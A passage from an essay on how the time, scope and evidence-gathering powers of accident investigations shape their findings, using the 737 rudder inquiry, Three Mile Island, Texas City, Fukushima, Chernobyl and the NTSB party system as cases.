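The first investigation lasted four months longer than the inquiry into flight 1282, and no fixed deadline forced the NTSB to close it. Another year with the same burnt unit and five-channel recorder would probably have achieved little. The finding changed mostly because of new evidence: a valve that investigators could test, a better recorder and a crew who survived.

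The second investigation, however, did need its extra time. The Eastwind incident happened 21 months after the Pittsburgh crash, and the first temperature tests took place two months later. A 12-month deadline would have forced the NTSB to report before either, and it might well have called the cause undetermined again.

The first team lacked a reason, as well as the time, to run a test that could in principle have supplied some of the missing evidence. In February 1997 Boeing jammed a valve that had never been in a crash, so somebody could have run a similar test in 1992. But Boeing chose that valve because it had the tightest fit that would pass the factory's checks, and it did so after seeing the valve from flight 427 stick. Without that clue, engineers testing an ordinary new valve in 1992 would probably have seen it work normally.

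Better recorders might have shortened both inquiries. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's failure to require them promptly, especially on the 737, had significantly hampered investigators. A recorder that captured the rudder's position and the force on the pedals would have shown within days, without years of analysis, whether the rudder had moved against the pilots' commands.

### Six months at Three Mile Island

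Investigators can sometimes find organisational causes much faster if they have enough staff and legal power. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

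Two weeks later, President Carter set up a 12-person commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months from its first meeting to report. Congress granted it the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and it published its report, *The Need for Change*, at the end of October 1979.

The commission looked beyond the operators' mistake and traced an earlier warning. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, though without serious damage. More than a year before the Pennsylvania accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the accident happened. The commission also found serious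 fault with the NRC's organisation and attitudes, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator.

A second inquiry gives a rough check on whether six months was enough. The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead a separate investigation, which reported in January 1980. It took longer than the commission but reached the same main conclusion, that management was a bigger problem than hardware. Their agreement is only limited evidence, because the two teams worked at the same time and used many of the same witnesses and records.

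Neither team could see inside the reactor. Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982, and later work showed that about half the core had melted, much more than most experts had thought in 1979. The commission had explained the organisational failures without knowing how bad the damage was.

The Kemeny Commission could finish in six months because the basic mechanical failure was clear early on, and most of the remaining evidence was in company files and people's memories. The 737 investigators had to find the mechanical fault before they could usefully ask why Boeing had designed the valve that way and why the FAA had approved it. The Kemeny Commission is therefore good evidence that a well-staffed team with subpoena power can find organisational causes in six months, but not that the same team could have found the rudder fault in that time.

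### Short deadlines in hospitals

Because hospitals analyse many incidents under short deadlines, researchers can examine the results in bulk, usually by grading the recommendations. On a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an action is strong if it changes equipment or the workplace so that the mistake becomes difficult or impossible, such as fitting a connector that will not attach to the wrong tube. Checklists and extra staff are intermediate. Training, new policies and warnings are weak because they depend on people remembering them.

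*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one large American academic institution. Only 106 proposed solutions. Training was the most common solution, at 20%. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

Other institutions also produced weak remedies. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. They rated 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses had no strong recommendation.

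Short deadlines may partly explain the weak remedies. A team with nine weeks can arrange a training session more easily than it can redesign a ward, and the Joint Commission asks for the action plan at the same time as the analysis. But neither study compared short deadlines with long ones, and the teams differed from the NTSB and the Kemeny Commission in other ways that could also lead to weak remedies. They were investigating their own employer, usually alongside their normal jobs, and they could not order a manufacturer to change a device. A strong remedy may also cost more than a hospital is willing to pay, however long the team has.

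The grades also cover only the type of remedy, which is weak evidence of whether the team found the right cause. A team might correctly identify a badly designed pump as the cause and still recommend training because it cannot redesign the pump.

A better test would be to compare analyses from the same hospitals before and after England dropped its 60-day limit. This would still be imperfect, since the new framework also changed which incidents hospitals investigate and how.

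### The cost of slow investigations

The CSB has no deadline, but more time does not always produce better findings. Some of its investigations have taken longer for reasons that had little to do with the evidence, so a report that takes four years may reflect far less than four years of work. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also audits the board, criticised it for failing to complete investigations on time and pointed to problems including staff turnover.

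A long investigation can leave other sites at risk. In April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. Hydrogen had weakened the steel at temperatures and pressures that the industry's standard chart treated as safe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report in May 2014. In the meantime, other refineries could keep using the same chart to decide which equipment to inspect.

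An even longer case began in May 2017, when dust explosions killed five workers at the Didion corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin. The CSB issued its report in December 2023, after the company had pleaded guilty to federal charges. The board cleared its backlog around the same time, but with its small staff and uncertain funding, it could easily build up another.

Late reports also cause less obvious problems. Witnesses forget details, managers leave, and a company may rebuild the plant before it receives the recommendations. These problems have to be weighed against the chance of finding something new, which in many investigations becomes small once the laboratory work and interviews are complete. The rudder inquiry was unusual because important tests came so late.

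### Quick warnings and slow explanations

Investigators usually handle this conflict by reporting in stages. They publish the facts early, warn of any danger as soon as they identify it, and explain the accident fully later. An urgent recommendation needs less proof than a finding of cause, because investigators often need to show only that something is dangerous and that a precaution is available.

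The NTSB used this approach during the rudder inquiry. The agency says it issued 20 recommendations before its final report on flight 427. In February 1995 it made three recommendations for better flight recorders, one of them marked urgent. It issued 14 more in October 1996 and three in February 1997, all at least two years before it settled on a probable cause. The FAA also required new procedures for pilots facing a jammed rudder. These measures only partly reduced the drawbacks of a long investigation. In 1999 the NTSB still considered many airlines' training in those procedures inadequate.

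Early action can work even when most of the evidence is missing. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and searchers did not recover its flight recorders until May 2011. But the aircraft had automatically sent maintenance messages that pointed to faulty airspeed readings, probably from iced-up sensors. Within three months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace that type of sensor. Investigators published the full explanation, including why the pilots had let the aircraft stall, in July 2012.

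The CSB has also made recommendations before finishing an investigation. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in and around temporary office trailers. That October, the board urged the industry to keep such trailers away from dangerous equipment. It could recommend this without knowing why the explosion had happened. The board published its final report in March 2007.

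The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of staged reporting failing to prevent another accident. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. The aircraft had a new automatic system called MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor, and that sensor was faulty.

Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA had issued an emergency directive. Both instructed pilots to respond to unwanted nose-down movement with an existing emergency procedure, but neither mentioned MCAS, the software that could cause it. Indonesia's investigators published their preliminary report within the 30 days that Annex 13 allows, including flight data that showed repeated automatic nose-down commands. Its two recommendations were addressed to Lion Air and concerned the airline's safety culture and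 paperwork. The investigators did not ask Boeing to change the software or the FAA to ground the aircraft.

In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It relied on pilots to recognise the problem and follow the procedure in time.

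On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as the procedure required, but could not raise the nose by hand at that speed. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, the FAA among the last.

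Indonesia published its final report on Lion Air on 25 October 2019, four days before the 12-month target. A country could therefore meet both of Annex 13's dates and still be too late to prevent a second crash. Even a six-month limit, like the Kemeny Commission's, would have been too long.

Earlier action was needed more than a faster final report. By the end of November 2018, Boeing and the FAA knew that one faulty sensor could set off MCAS and that the system could act again after pilots countered it. They could have stopped the flights without a full account of Lion Air's maintenance or the aircraft's certification. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised the assumption that pilots would respond correctly, because Boeing had not properly considered how several alarms at once would affect them. An urgent recommendation on that point in November 2018 might have changed the FAA's decision,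 although the FAA could have rejected it.

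## Which questions, dates and organisations an investigation may cover

Extra time helps investigators only with questions they are allowed to ask. The terms of reference can limit an investigation to certain questions, dates and organisations, and can bar it from examining the regulator or the planned remedy. Any of these limits can end the search for causes before investigators reach a condition that somebody could correct.

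The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery illustrates all four. On 23 March, operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They left a drain valve closed for more than three hours, and a distillation tower filled with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge showed the level falling below nine feet while it was actually rising to 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a disposal vessel that vented to the open air, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of its stack in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) published these details at the end of its investigation.

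### How each limit shortens the causal chain

If investigators had been asked only how the tower overfilled, they could have stopped at the closed valve and the faulty gauge. Those findings would have been correct, but they would not have explained why one person was running three process units from the control room, or why operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Some reviews start with a fixed list of questions, such as the seven set for the OpenAI review.

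The start date matters because the drum had vented into the air since the 1950s. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then dropped the citation. In 1997 Amoco, the previous owner, replaced the drum with an identical one, although its own standards recommended connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. An investigation that began with BP's takeover in 1999 would not have covered either of these missed chances to make the refinery safer. The end date matters too, because the refinery had two more serious incidents in the summer of 2005, which helped persuade the CSB that the problem went beyond one unit.

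An investigation limited to certain organisations can exclude the people who set a plant's budget. The chief executive of the BP group ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, so an inquiry confined to the Texas subsidiary could have described the shortage of operators without examining the decision behind it.

The regulator is often the hardest organisation to include in an investigation. OSHA had made only one planned process-safety inspection of BP's Texas City refinery, in 1998, although ten workers died there in the twenty years before the 2005 explosion. OSHA was unlikely to use its enforcement case against BP, which ended in a penalty of more than $21 million, to examine why it had not inspected the refinery more often.

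Investigators who are not allowed to examine the planned remedy cannot tell whether it addresses the cause they have found. Even when they are allowed to examine it, the remedy can be too new to judge. When outside experts reviewed BP's refineries in 2006, the company had already announced many changes. The experts listed the changes, wrote that their effect remained to be seen, and recommended that BP hire an independent monitor for at least five years.

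### Two investigations of BP

Those experts belonged to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former US secretary of state James Baker. The CSB had proposed the panel in August 2005, in its first urgent recommendation. BP agreed and paid for the panel. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of event chains. Because the CSB continued its own investigation, the two bodies had deliberately different scopes, and neither set out to check the other's work.

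Under its charter, the Baker Panel assessed BP's safety culture, corporate oversight and safety management at five American refineries. It could not assign blame, and it had to "avoid duplicating the efforts of the CSB to determine the specific root causes". Over almost 15 months, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed more than 340,000 pages. Its consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City the panel relied mainly on an audit that BP had commissioned under its settlement with OSHA, though it could send its own consultants to observe and do further work. It also surveyed the workforce, and 7,451 of 10,298 people (72%) answered.

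The panel found that all five refineries had weak process safety and tolerated serious departures from safe practice. BP had judged its safety mainly by injury rates, which include slips and falls but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Some refineries were worse than others. Managers and workers trusted each other at Cherry Point in Washington, for example, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

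The CSB had a single accident to explain and could investigate any of its causes. Its investigators arrived the day after the explosion and took almost exactly two years. They interviewed 370 witnesses, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested equipment and modelled the blast. They found that after the 1999 budget cut the refinery had reduced the number of control-room operators in that area from two to one, and that in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit. A BP hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. A legally required study of the tower's pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

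Because the panel looked more widely at BP, it found a hazard at Whiting, Indiana. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found pressure trapped between several rupture discs and relief valves. A rupture disc is a thin plate that should burst when pressure in a vessel gets too high, and pressure on its far side can stop it from bursting in time. Operators' logs had shown the problem at seven of eight discs for two years. BP corrected it quickly. The CSB's inquiry into Texas City would not have found the problem, because there had been no explosion on the Whiting tower to investigate.

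The panel and the CSB asked different questions about BP's cost-cutting. The panel did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money. Two months later the CSB concluded that cost-cutting had left Texas City "vulnerable to a catastrophe". These findings are compatible, because a company can cut a budget without checking how the cut will affect safety. The CSB's question was more useful, because preventing the next accident requires knowing whether the cuts made it more likely, whatever the executives intended.

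BP gave the panel about 175,000 pages on Texas City alone, so the panel's charter probably explains much of the difference. Limited access may explain some of it. The panel had no subpoena power, BP withheld a small number of documents as sensitive (including some on budgets, though it described the contents of some orally), and nobody ran a general search of the company's email for the panel. The CSB, however, published internal emails with its findings. When the CSB first described the budget cuts in October 2006, a BP spokesman agreed that the accident had been preventable but said the company did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

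The CSB could also examine OSHA, which lay outside the panel's charter. Between 1995 and 2005, federal OSHA carried out only nine of the long, technical inspections it had designed for hazardous plants, none at a refinery. Although the board had permission to examine OSHA, the agency did not always comply when the board began asking about specific incidents at Texas City, according to The Vindicator's *OSHA at fault in fatal blast at BP refinery, report says*. CBS News reported that OSHA's enforcement director defended the agency's priorities, saying it had worked hard to direct its resources where it thought they should go.

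The recommendations followed the same division. The Baker Panel addressed all ten of its recommendations to BP. The CSB also made recommendations to OSHA, the oil industry's trade association and the main refinery union, and it asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers and budget cuts. Neither report guaranteed a lasting improvement. The Baker Panel warned about the safety culture at the Toledo refinery in 2007, and two workers died in a fire there in 2022. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) linked that fire to Texas City.

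### Four inquiries into Fukushima

The teams investigating the Texas City accident divided the questions between them. Several inquiries into the Fukushima accident each tried to explain the whole event, and they disagreed about two possible causes.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out most of the remaining power. Without adequate cooling, the cores of three reactors melted.

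The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), investigated itself. It blamed a tsunami far larger than it had expected and found no sign that the earthquake had damaged important safety equipment. A company can explain what its operators did, but it is badly placed to investigate whether it had pressed the regulator for weak rules. In October 2012, four months after the final report, a TEPCO reform team admitted that the company could have prepared better and had held back partly for fear of lawsuits and protests. TEPCO probably already knew about those fears when it issued the final report, but the reform team was answering a different question from the earlier investigation.

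The Japanese cabinet set up an Investigation Committee under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor. In his *Inaugural Message from the Chairperson of the Investigation Committee* (2011), Hatamura ruled out pursuing individual responsibility as an objective. The committee was independent of the nuclear agencies, but officials from various ministries worked in its secretariat. According to the *Introduction* to the committee's final report, these officials considered creating a team to examine legal regulation but decided that the three existing teams already covered the necessary issues.

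Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law creating its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission. The commission could examine the cabinet and the regulators as well as TEPCO, but future energy policy was outside its scope.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members are governments, reported last, drawing on some 180 experts from 42 countries. Flory (2015) explained in *Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the agency used the safety standards in place at the time as its reference. That is a fair way to judge the people involved, but it makes the report a weaker test of whether the standards were good enough.

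| Inquiry | Mandate and time | Evidence | Did the earthquake damage safety equipment? | Relations between regulator and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | Company's own committee; June 2011 to June 2012 | Its own staff, records and plant data | Found no damage to important equipment before the tsunami | No finding of collusion |
| Government committee | Cabinet decision; May 2011 to July 2012 | 772 people, about 1,479 hours of interviews | Considered a serious leak before the tsunami unlikely | Regulator fell short; industry and government believed a "myth of safety" |
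| Parliamentary commission | Special law; December 2011 to July 2012 | 1,167 people, more than 900 hours of interviews | Could not rule it out, especially at Unit 1 | Collusion led to the accident |
| IAEA | Director general's report; more than two years, to 2015 | About 180 experts, 341 reference documents | No indication that shaking affected the main safety features | Operators assumed the plants were safe, and regulators did not challenge them |

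### Did the earthquake damage the reactor?

The parliamentary commission suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. It argued that a small crack in a pipe might not show up on the instruments but could drain tens of tons of coolant in about ten hours. One of the unit's emergency power systems seemed to have failed too early for the tsunami to be the cause. Workers had also seen water leaking on the fourth floor immediately after the earthquake.

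That floor held the pipes of the isolation condensers, a backup system that cools a reactor by passing its steam through tubes in a tank of water. Members of the commission planned to inspect the pipes, but in February 2012 a TEPCO official told them the floor was in complete darkness. This was false, but they had cancelled the visit by the time they found out. The Japan Times reported in *Tepco's misstatements in probe unintentional* (2013) that a panel of three lawyers hired by TEPCO concluded the official had misunderstood the conditions. The panel had approached former members of the commission, but all 26 people it interviewed were TEPCO insiders, according to a newspaper analysis in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, *TEPCO inquiry admits 'misinformation,' but critics demand more*.

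Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012, and its staff did enter the building. They tested several of the commission's claims, and the NRA's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) reported results that mostly contradicted them.

The NRA found no plant data indicating a coolant leak between the earthquake and the tsunami. Its pressure calculations showed that any leak must have been within the rate the operating rules allow. At that rate, Unit 1 would have lost at most 2.3 of its roughly 200 tons of coolant in ten hours. Newly available recordings showed that the power failed between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, about when seawater entered the turbine building. The NRA judged that the water had short-circuited the switchgear.

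The NRA also gave a less alarming explanation for the leak on the fourth floor. The earthquake had made water slosh out of the spent fuel pool on the floor above into an overflow chamber, and pressure forced it out through gaps between the panels. This explanation fits a witness's report that the water gushed. Chihiro Kamisawa, who had helped the commission and worked for an anti-nuclear group, had cited that report in Nuke Info Tokyo's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* to dispute TEPCO's account that the water seeped through ducts.

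The earthquake very probably did not cause the meltdown at Unit 1 by damaging its safety equipment. The NRA's evidence for this is specific, and NS Energy reported that the IAEA's experts found no indication that shaking had affected the main safety features. Some uncertainty remains because the NRA could not determine whether two valves in one of the isolation condensers were open or closed. Operators had told the commission that they shut the condensers down to check for leaks, but the Diet's library refused to let the NRA see their testimony. The NRA also had an interest in the answer, since proof that shaking alone could wreck a reactor would have raised doubts about other Japanese plants.

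The commission correctly pointed out that TEPCO had done few of the required earthquake checks and little of the strengthening work, but it was probably wrong about the consequences. Although its broad scope allowed it to reopen a question that TEPCO had closed too quickly, it needed an inspection and better data to answer that question.

### Was collusion a root cause?

The commission made a stronger case about the regulator. It concluded that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, yet the regulators did not require protection against one. In the 1990s, regulators had asked power companies to write the justification for not planning for a long power failure. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA),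 was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The government committee also criticised NISA, but described a weaker and less deliberate failure. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) noted that NISA had too few staff for international work and had mostly failed to bring Japanese rules into line with international standards. The committee concluded that both government and industry had believed a severe accident could not happen in Japan. The IAEA similarly described an accident on this scale as "simply unthinkable" to the people responsible, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*.

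The disagreement is about why the regulators gave way. Officials who sincerely believed the plants were safe needed someone to challenge them, while officials who recognised a danger and still deferred to the company needed more independence from it. Simple overconfidence is hard to reconcile with the 2006 warning or with TEPCO's later admission that it had worried about lawsuits. But collusion suggests an understanding between the two sides, and a regulator that depends on a company's expertise can defer to it without one.

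The regulators' dependence on the industry meets the definition of a root cause, because a regulator willing to insist on flood protection could have prevented this accident and others like it. The evidence that regulators and industry deliberately arranged this is weaker. Whether they did mattered less to the main remedy than the argument over it suggests. The government committee had also called for a stronger regulator, and Japan replaced NISA with the NRA, which was placed outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

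Scope alone does not explain why the two Japanese inquiries differed. Hatamura's committee was free to criticise NISA and did so. But it also relied on civil servants, decided not to set up a team on regulation and avoided questions of individual responsibility. Any of these could have softened its conclusions.

### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow scope may help investigators finish sooner, study one question more deeply, get more cooperation and avoid arguments about legal liability.

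The best-supported benefit of a narrow scope is that investigators can study each question in more depth. The Baker Panel could survey thousands of workers about safety culture partly because it did not have to reconstruct an explosion. The parliamentary commission on Fukushima had about seven months to cover the reactors, the evacuation, the government's crisis management and decades of regulation. The NRA took a short list of technical questions from the commission's report and, with two more years and access to the building, settled most of them.

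These cases offer little support for the claim that a narrow scope makes an investigation faster. The Baker Panel took twice as long as the parliamentary commission, despite its narrower charter, and the Kemeny Commission covered a wide range of causes in six months. A narrow question saves time mainly when it concerns a single precaution, as with the CSB's early warning about trailers.

BP cooperated well with the Baker Panel and made available every corporate manager the panel asked to interview, including the chief executive, John Browne. Hourly workers spoke without company lawyers present, and the panel thought they were generally candid. But BP also voluntarily gave documents and interviews to the CSB, which was investigating causes and budgets. BP had less choice there, because the CSB could have issued subpoenas if BP had refused. A narrow scope may therefore help a panel with no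 legal powers get cooperation, but an investigator with such powers may not need one.

Liability was a concern after Texas City because BP faced lawsuits from victims. The Baker Panel wrote that it did not intend its findings for use in court and had not tried to gather evidence that a court would accept. Leaving out the causes of the accident is a drastic way to deal with this problem. American law instead bars the use of the CSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so the board can explain an accident without deciding who should pay for it.

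### When readers mistake a partial inquiry for a full one

The Baker Panel stated its limits near the start of its executive summary and named the CSB as the body investigating the causes. Some journalists still missed the distinction. Izundu, writing in the Oil & Gas Journal, described it as a panel "investigating the explosion", and Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* (2007) carried a subheading about the failings that "led to Texas City disaster". The confusion did little harm, because the CSB published its findings two months later.

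The government committee on Fukushima was less clear, mentioning only in a footnote that it had decided not to create a team on legal regulation. A reader of its criticism of NISA could easily assume that a dedicated team had examined the regulations.

Investigators should therefore list the questions they left out next to their main findings, where journalists and officials will see them, and name whoever is working on those questions. If nobody is, they should say so. If the CSB had not been investigating Texas City, the explosion would have gone unexplained, however clearly the Baker Panel stated its limits.

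## Powers to obtain evidence, interview people and test equipment

A broad scope lets investigators ask a question, but they need evidence to answer it, as the parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima showed. Investigators' access to evidence can be divided into roughly five levels.

| Grade of access | What investigators can do | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Study the documents and data that the organisation selects | The organisation leaves something out, and they cannot tell |
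| Requesting | Ask for more documents, data and interviews | They ask only for what they suspect exists, and the organisation can refuse |
| Compelling | Order people to hand over documents and testify | Nobody kept the record, witnesses forget, or a court fight takes years |
| Holding | Take custody of wreckage and equipment | Damage, repairs or rescue work changed it first |
| Testing | Choose and run their own tests | Conditions differ from those in the accident, or nobody thinks of the right test |

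Selection bias is the main danger in the first two grades. If a company hands over 100,000 pages, how staff chose them matters more than how many there are. Even honest staff who believe that an operator made a mistake will naturally look for records of what the operator did. Reading more of those records makes investigators more confident without making them more likely to be right. METR's researchers ran this risk at OpenAI.

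Legal powers reduce the bias because investigators can demand a whole class of records, such as every email about a valve, and look for gaps. Investigators can't recover a record that nobody made, such as the removal record for the door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282. Witnesses who have to testify may also say little unless the law protects their statements.

### What the Soviet delegation left out

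The two international reports on Chernobyl are the clearest pair for judging the effect of access.

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had kept the reactor running by withdrawing almost all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Soon after the test began, they triggered an emergency shutdown, but the power surged and the reactor exploded.

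That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a five-day meeting in Vienna. They brought a working document, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), which drew on the conclusions of a Soviet government commission. Their audience included the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA. INSAG and the Soviet experts then wrote an agreed report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. It gave great weight to the Soviet claim that operators had broken an improbable number of rules at once.

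INSAG had no way to check those rules. Its members found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop another, as they acknowledged six years later in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. INSAG-1 did warn that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. But according to an article in *Nuclear Engineering International*, Western nuclear experts repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error because they wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

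The Soviet delegation did disclose one of the reactor's two main design faults, its positive void coefficient. In the Chernobyl design, known as the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more uranium, while the cooling water mainly acts to absorb them. When the water boils, the steam bubbles, or voids, absorb fewer neutrons than the water did, so the reaction speeds up, produces more heat and boils more water. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity (the reaction's tendency to grow or shrink) divided by the change in the share of coolant that is steam. It is positive when boiling increases reactivity. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

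Engineers compare changes in reactivity with β, the small fraction of neutrons that the fuel releases after a delay. Once the extra reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, much too fast for control rods to stop. Losing all the coolant would have lowered reactivity by about 2β in an RBMK with fresh fuel, but raised it by 4β to 5β in one that had been running for a long time.

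The delegation did not mention the other fault, in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way back in, and as it came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

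The danger depended on how much control-rod absorption was left in the core. The rules required at least the equivalent of 15 rods. Calculations after the accident showed that with only seven, about the level that night, the emergency shutdown the operators triggered would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds instead of reducing it.

INSAG-7 also reversed or qualified several of the supposed violations:

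| What the operators did | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switched off the emergency core cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had; it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
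| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but they did not know how dangerous it was |

The supposed 700-megawatt limit came from remarks that Soviet experts made in the week after the meeting. The operators also had no convenient way to track the figure for the rods. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and no alarm sounded when the figure fell too low.

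INSAG-7 shifted most of the blame to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture among Soviet designers, operators and regulators, but INSAG still considered it inexcusable that the operators had changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, later argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was also wrong, for example about where in the core the water had started to boil. He had an obvious interest in the answer, as did the people who wrote the account he was disputing.

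### Access or the passing of time?

Better access may not explain the whole difference between the two reports, because they are six years apart and computer modelling improved a great deal in that time. Three-dimensional models good enough for this reactor had become available only shortly before the accident.

Researchers uncovered the rod fault surprisingly quickly through analysis alone. In late 1986, they recalculated the power surge using the data from Vienna, which included the positions of the rods and the distribution of power in the core. Some found that boiling could not easily account for a surge as fast as the Soviet experts had described, so they looked for another source of reactivity. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest the rods in public, and Soviet experts confirmed the effect at a conference in 1987. People with the time and skill to check the numbers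 can therefore sometimes find what a selective account leaves out.

Calculations could not show who had already known about the rod effect. Engineers had measured it in late 1983 while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. By early June 1986, the government commission had received reports describing some of the reactor's design defects. The papers that the IAEA received in August included none of this.

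A commission set up by the Soviet nuclear regulator in February 1990 compiled this history, and INSAG-7 reprinted its report. The regulator had reasons to stress the designers' failures, but its commission also criticised earlier regulators and cited dated documents and measurements. Soviet institutions had become much more open by then, but an investigator with the right to see the designer's files could have found the 1983 warning in 1986, without waiting for better computers or a change in Soviet politics.

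INSAG had no more power to obtain evidence in 1992 than in 1986. It still relied on what Soviet institutions gave it, and it described many safety improvements only as things it "has been told" about. The material it received had improved, partly because the regulator's commission openly disagreed with the official version, but INSAG still could not say for certain what had started the power surge at Chernobyl.

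The omission probably did less harm to the safety of other RBMKs than one might expect, because Soviet engineers knew about the faults and began to develop changes immediately after the accident. These changes eventually included redesigned rods and a new system that could shut the reactor down in 2.5 seconds. The regulator's commission pointed out that the repairs fitted badly with an official account that blamed only the staff. The omission misled foreign experts, the public and anyone who had to judge the operators.

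### When manufacturers help to investigate

The NTSB has the legal powers that INSAG lacked, but it still depends on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident to provide technical experts. The FAA takes part by law, and the others are usually the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. Their experts join groups led by NTSB specialists, help to collect and test evidence, and check the factual notes. They do not take part in the NTSB's analysis or vote on the cause, although each party may submit its own conclusions. The NTSB does not admit lawyers or insurers, and victims' families cannot become parties.

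The agency is too small to work without this help. Salon (1999) reported that it had about 400 staff, 130 of whom worked on aviation, and investigated more than 2,000 air accidents a year, mostly involving small private aircraft. It could not employ a specialist in every valve and computer on every airliner, and the engineers who designed a part usually know best how it can fail.

The manufacturers and airlines that help investigators may also have the most to lose. After several difficult crashes, Jim Hall, then chair of the NTSB, asked the research organisation RAND to examine how the agency investigated. RAND published a summary in 1999 and the full study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a year later. The study described a conflict of interest, in that a company that helps to establish the facts of a crash often has to defend itself in court over the same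 crash. Its experts may influence the result without lying, by suggesting one test and not another or by answering only the question that the investigator asked.

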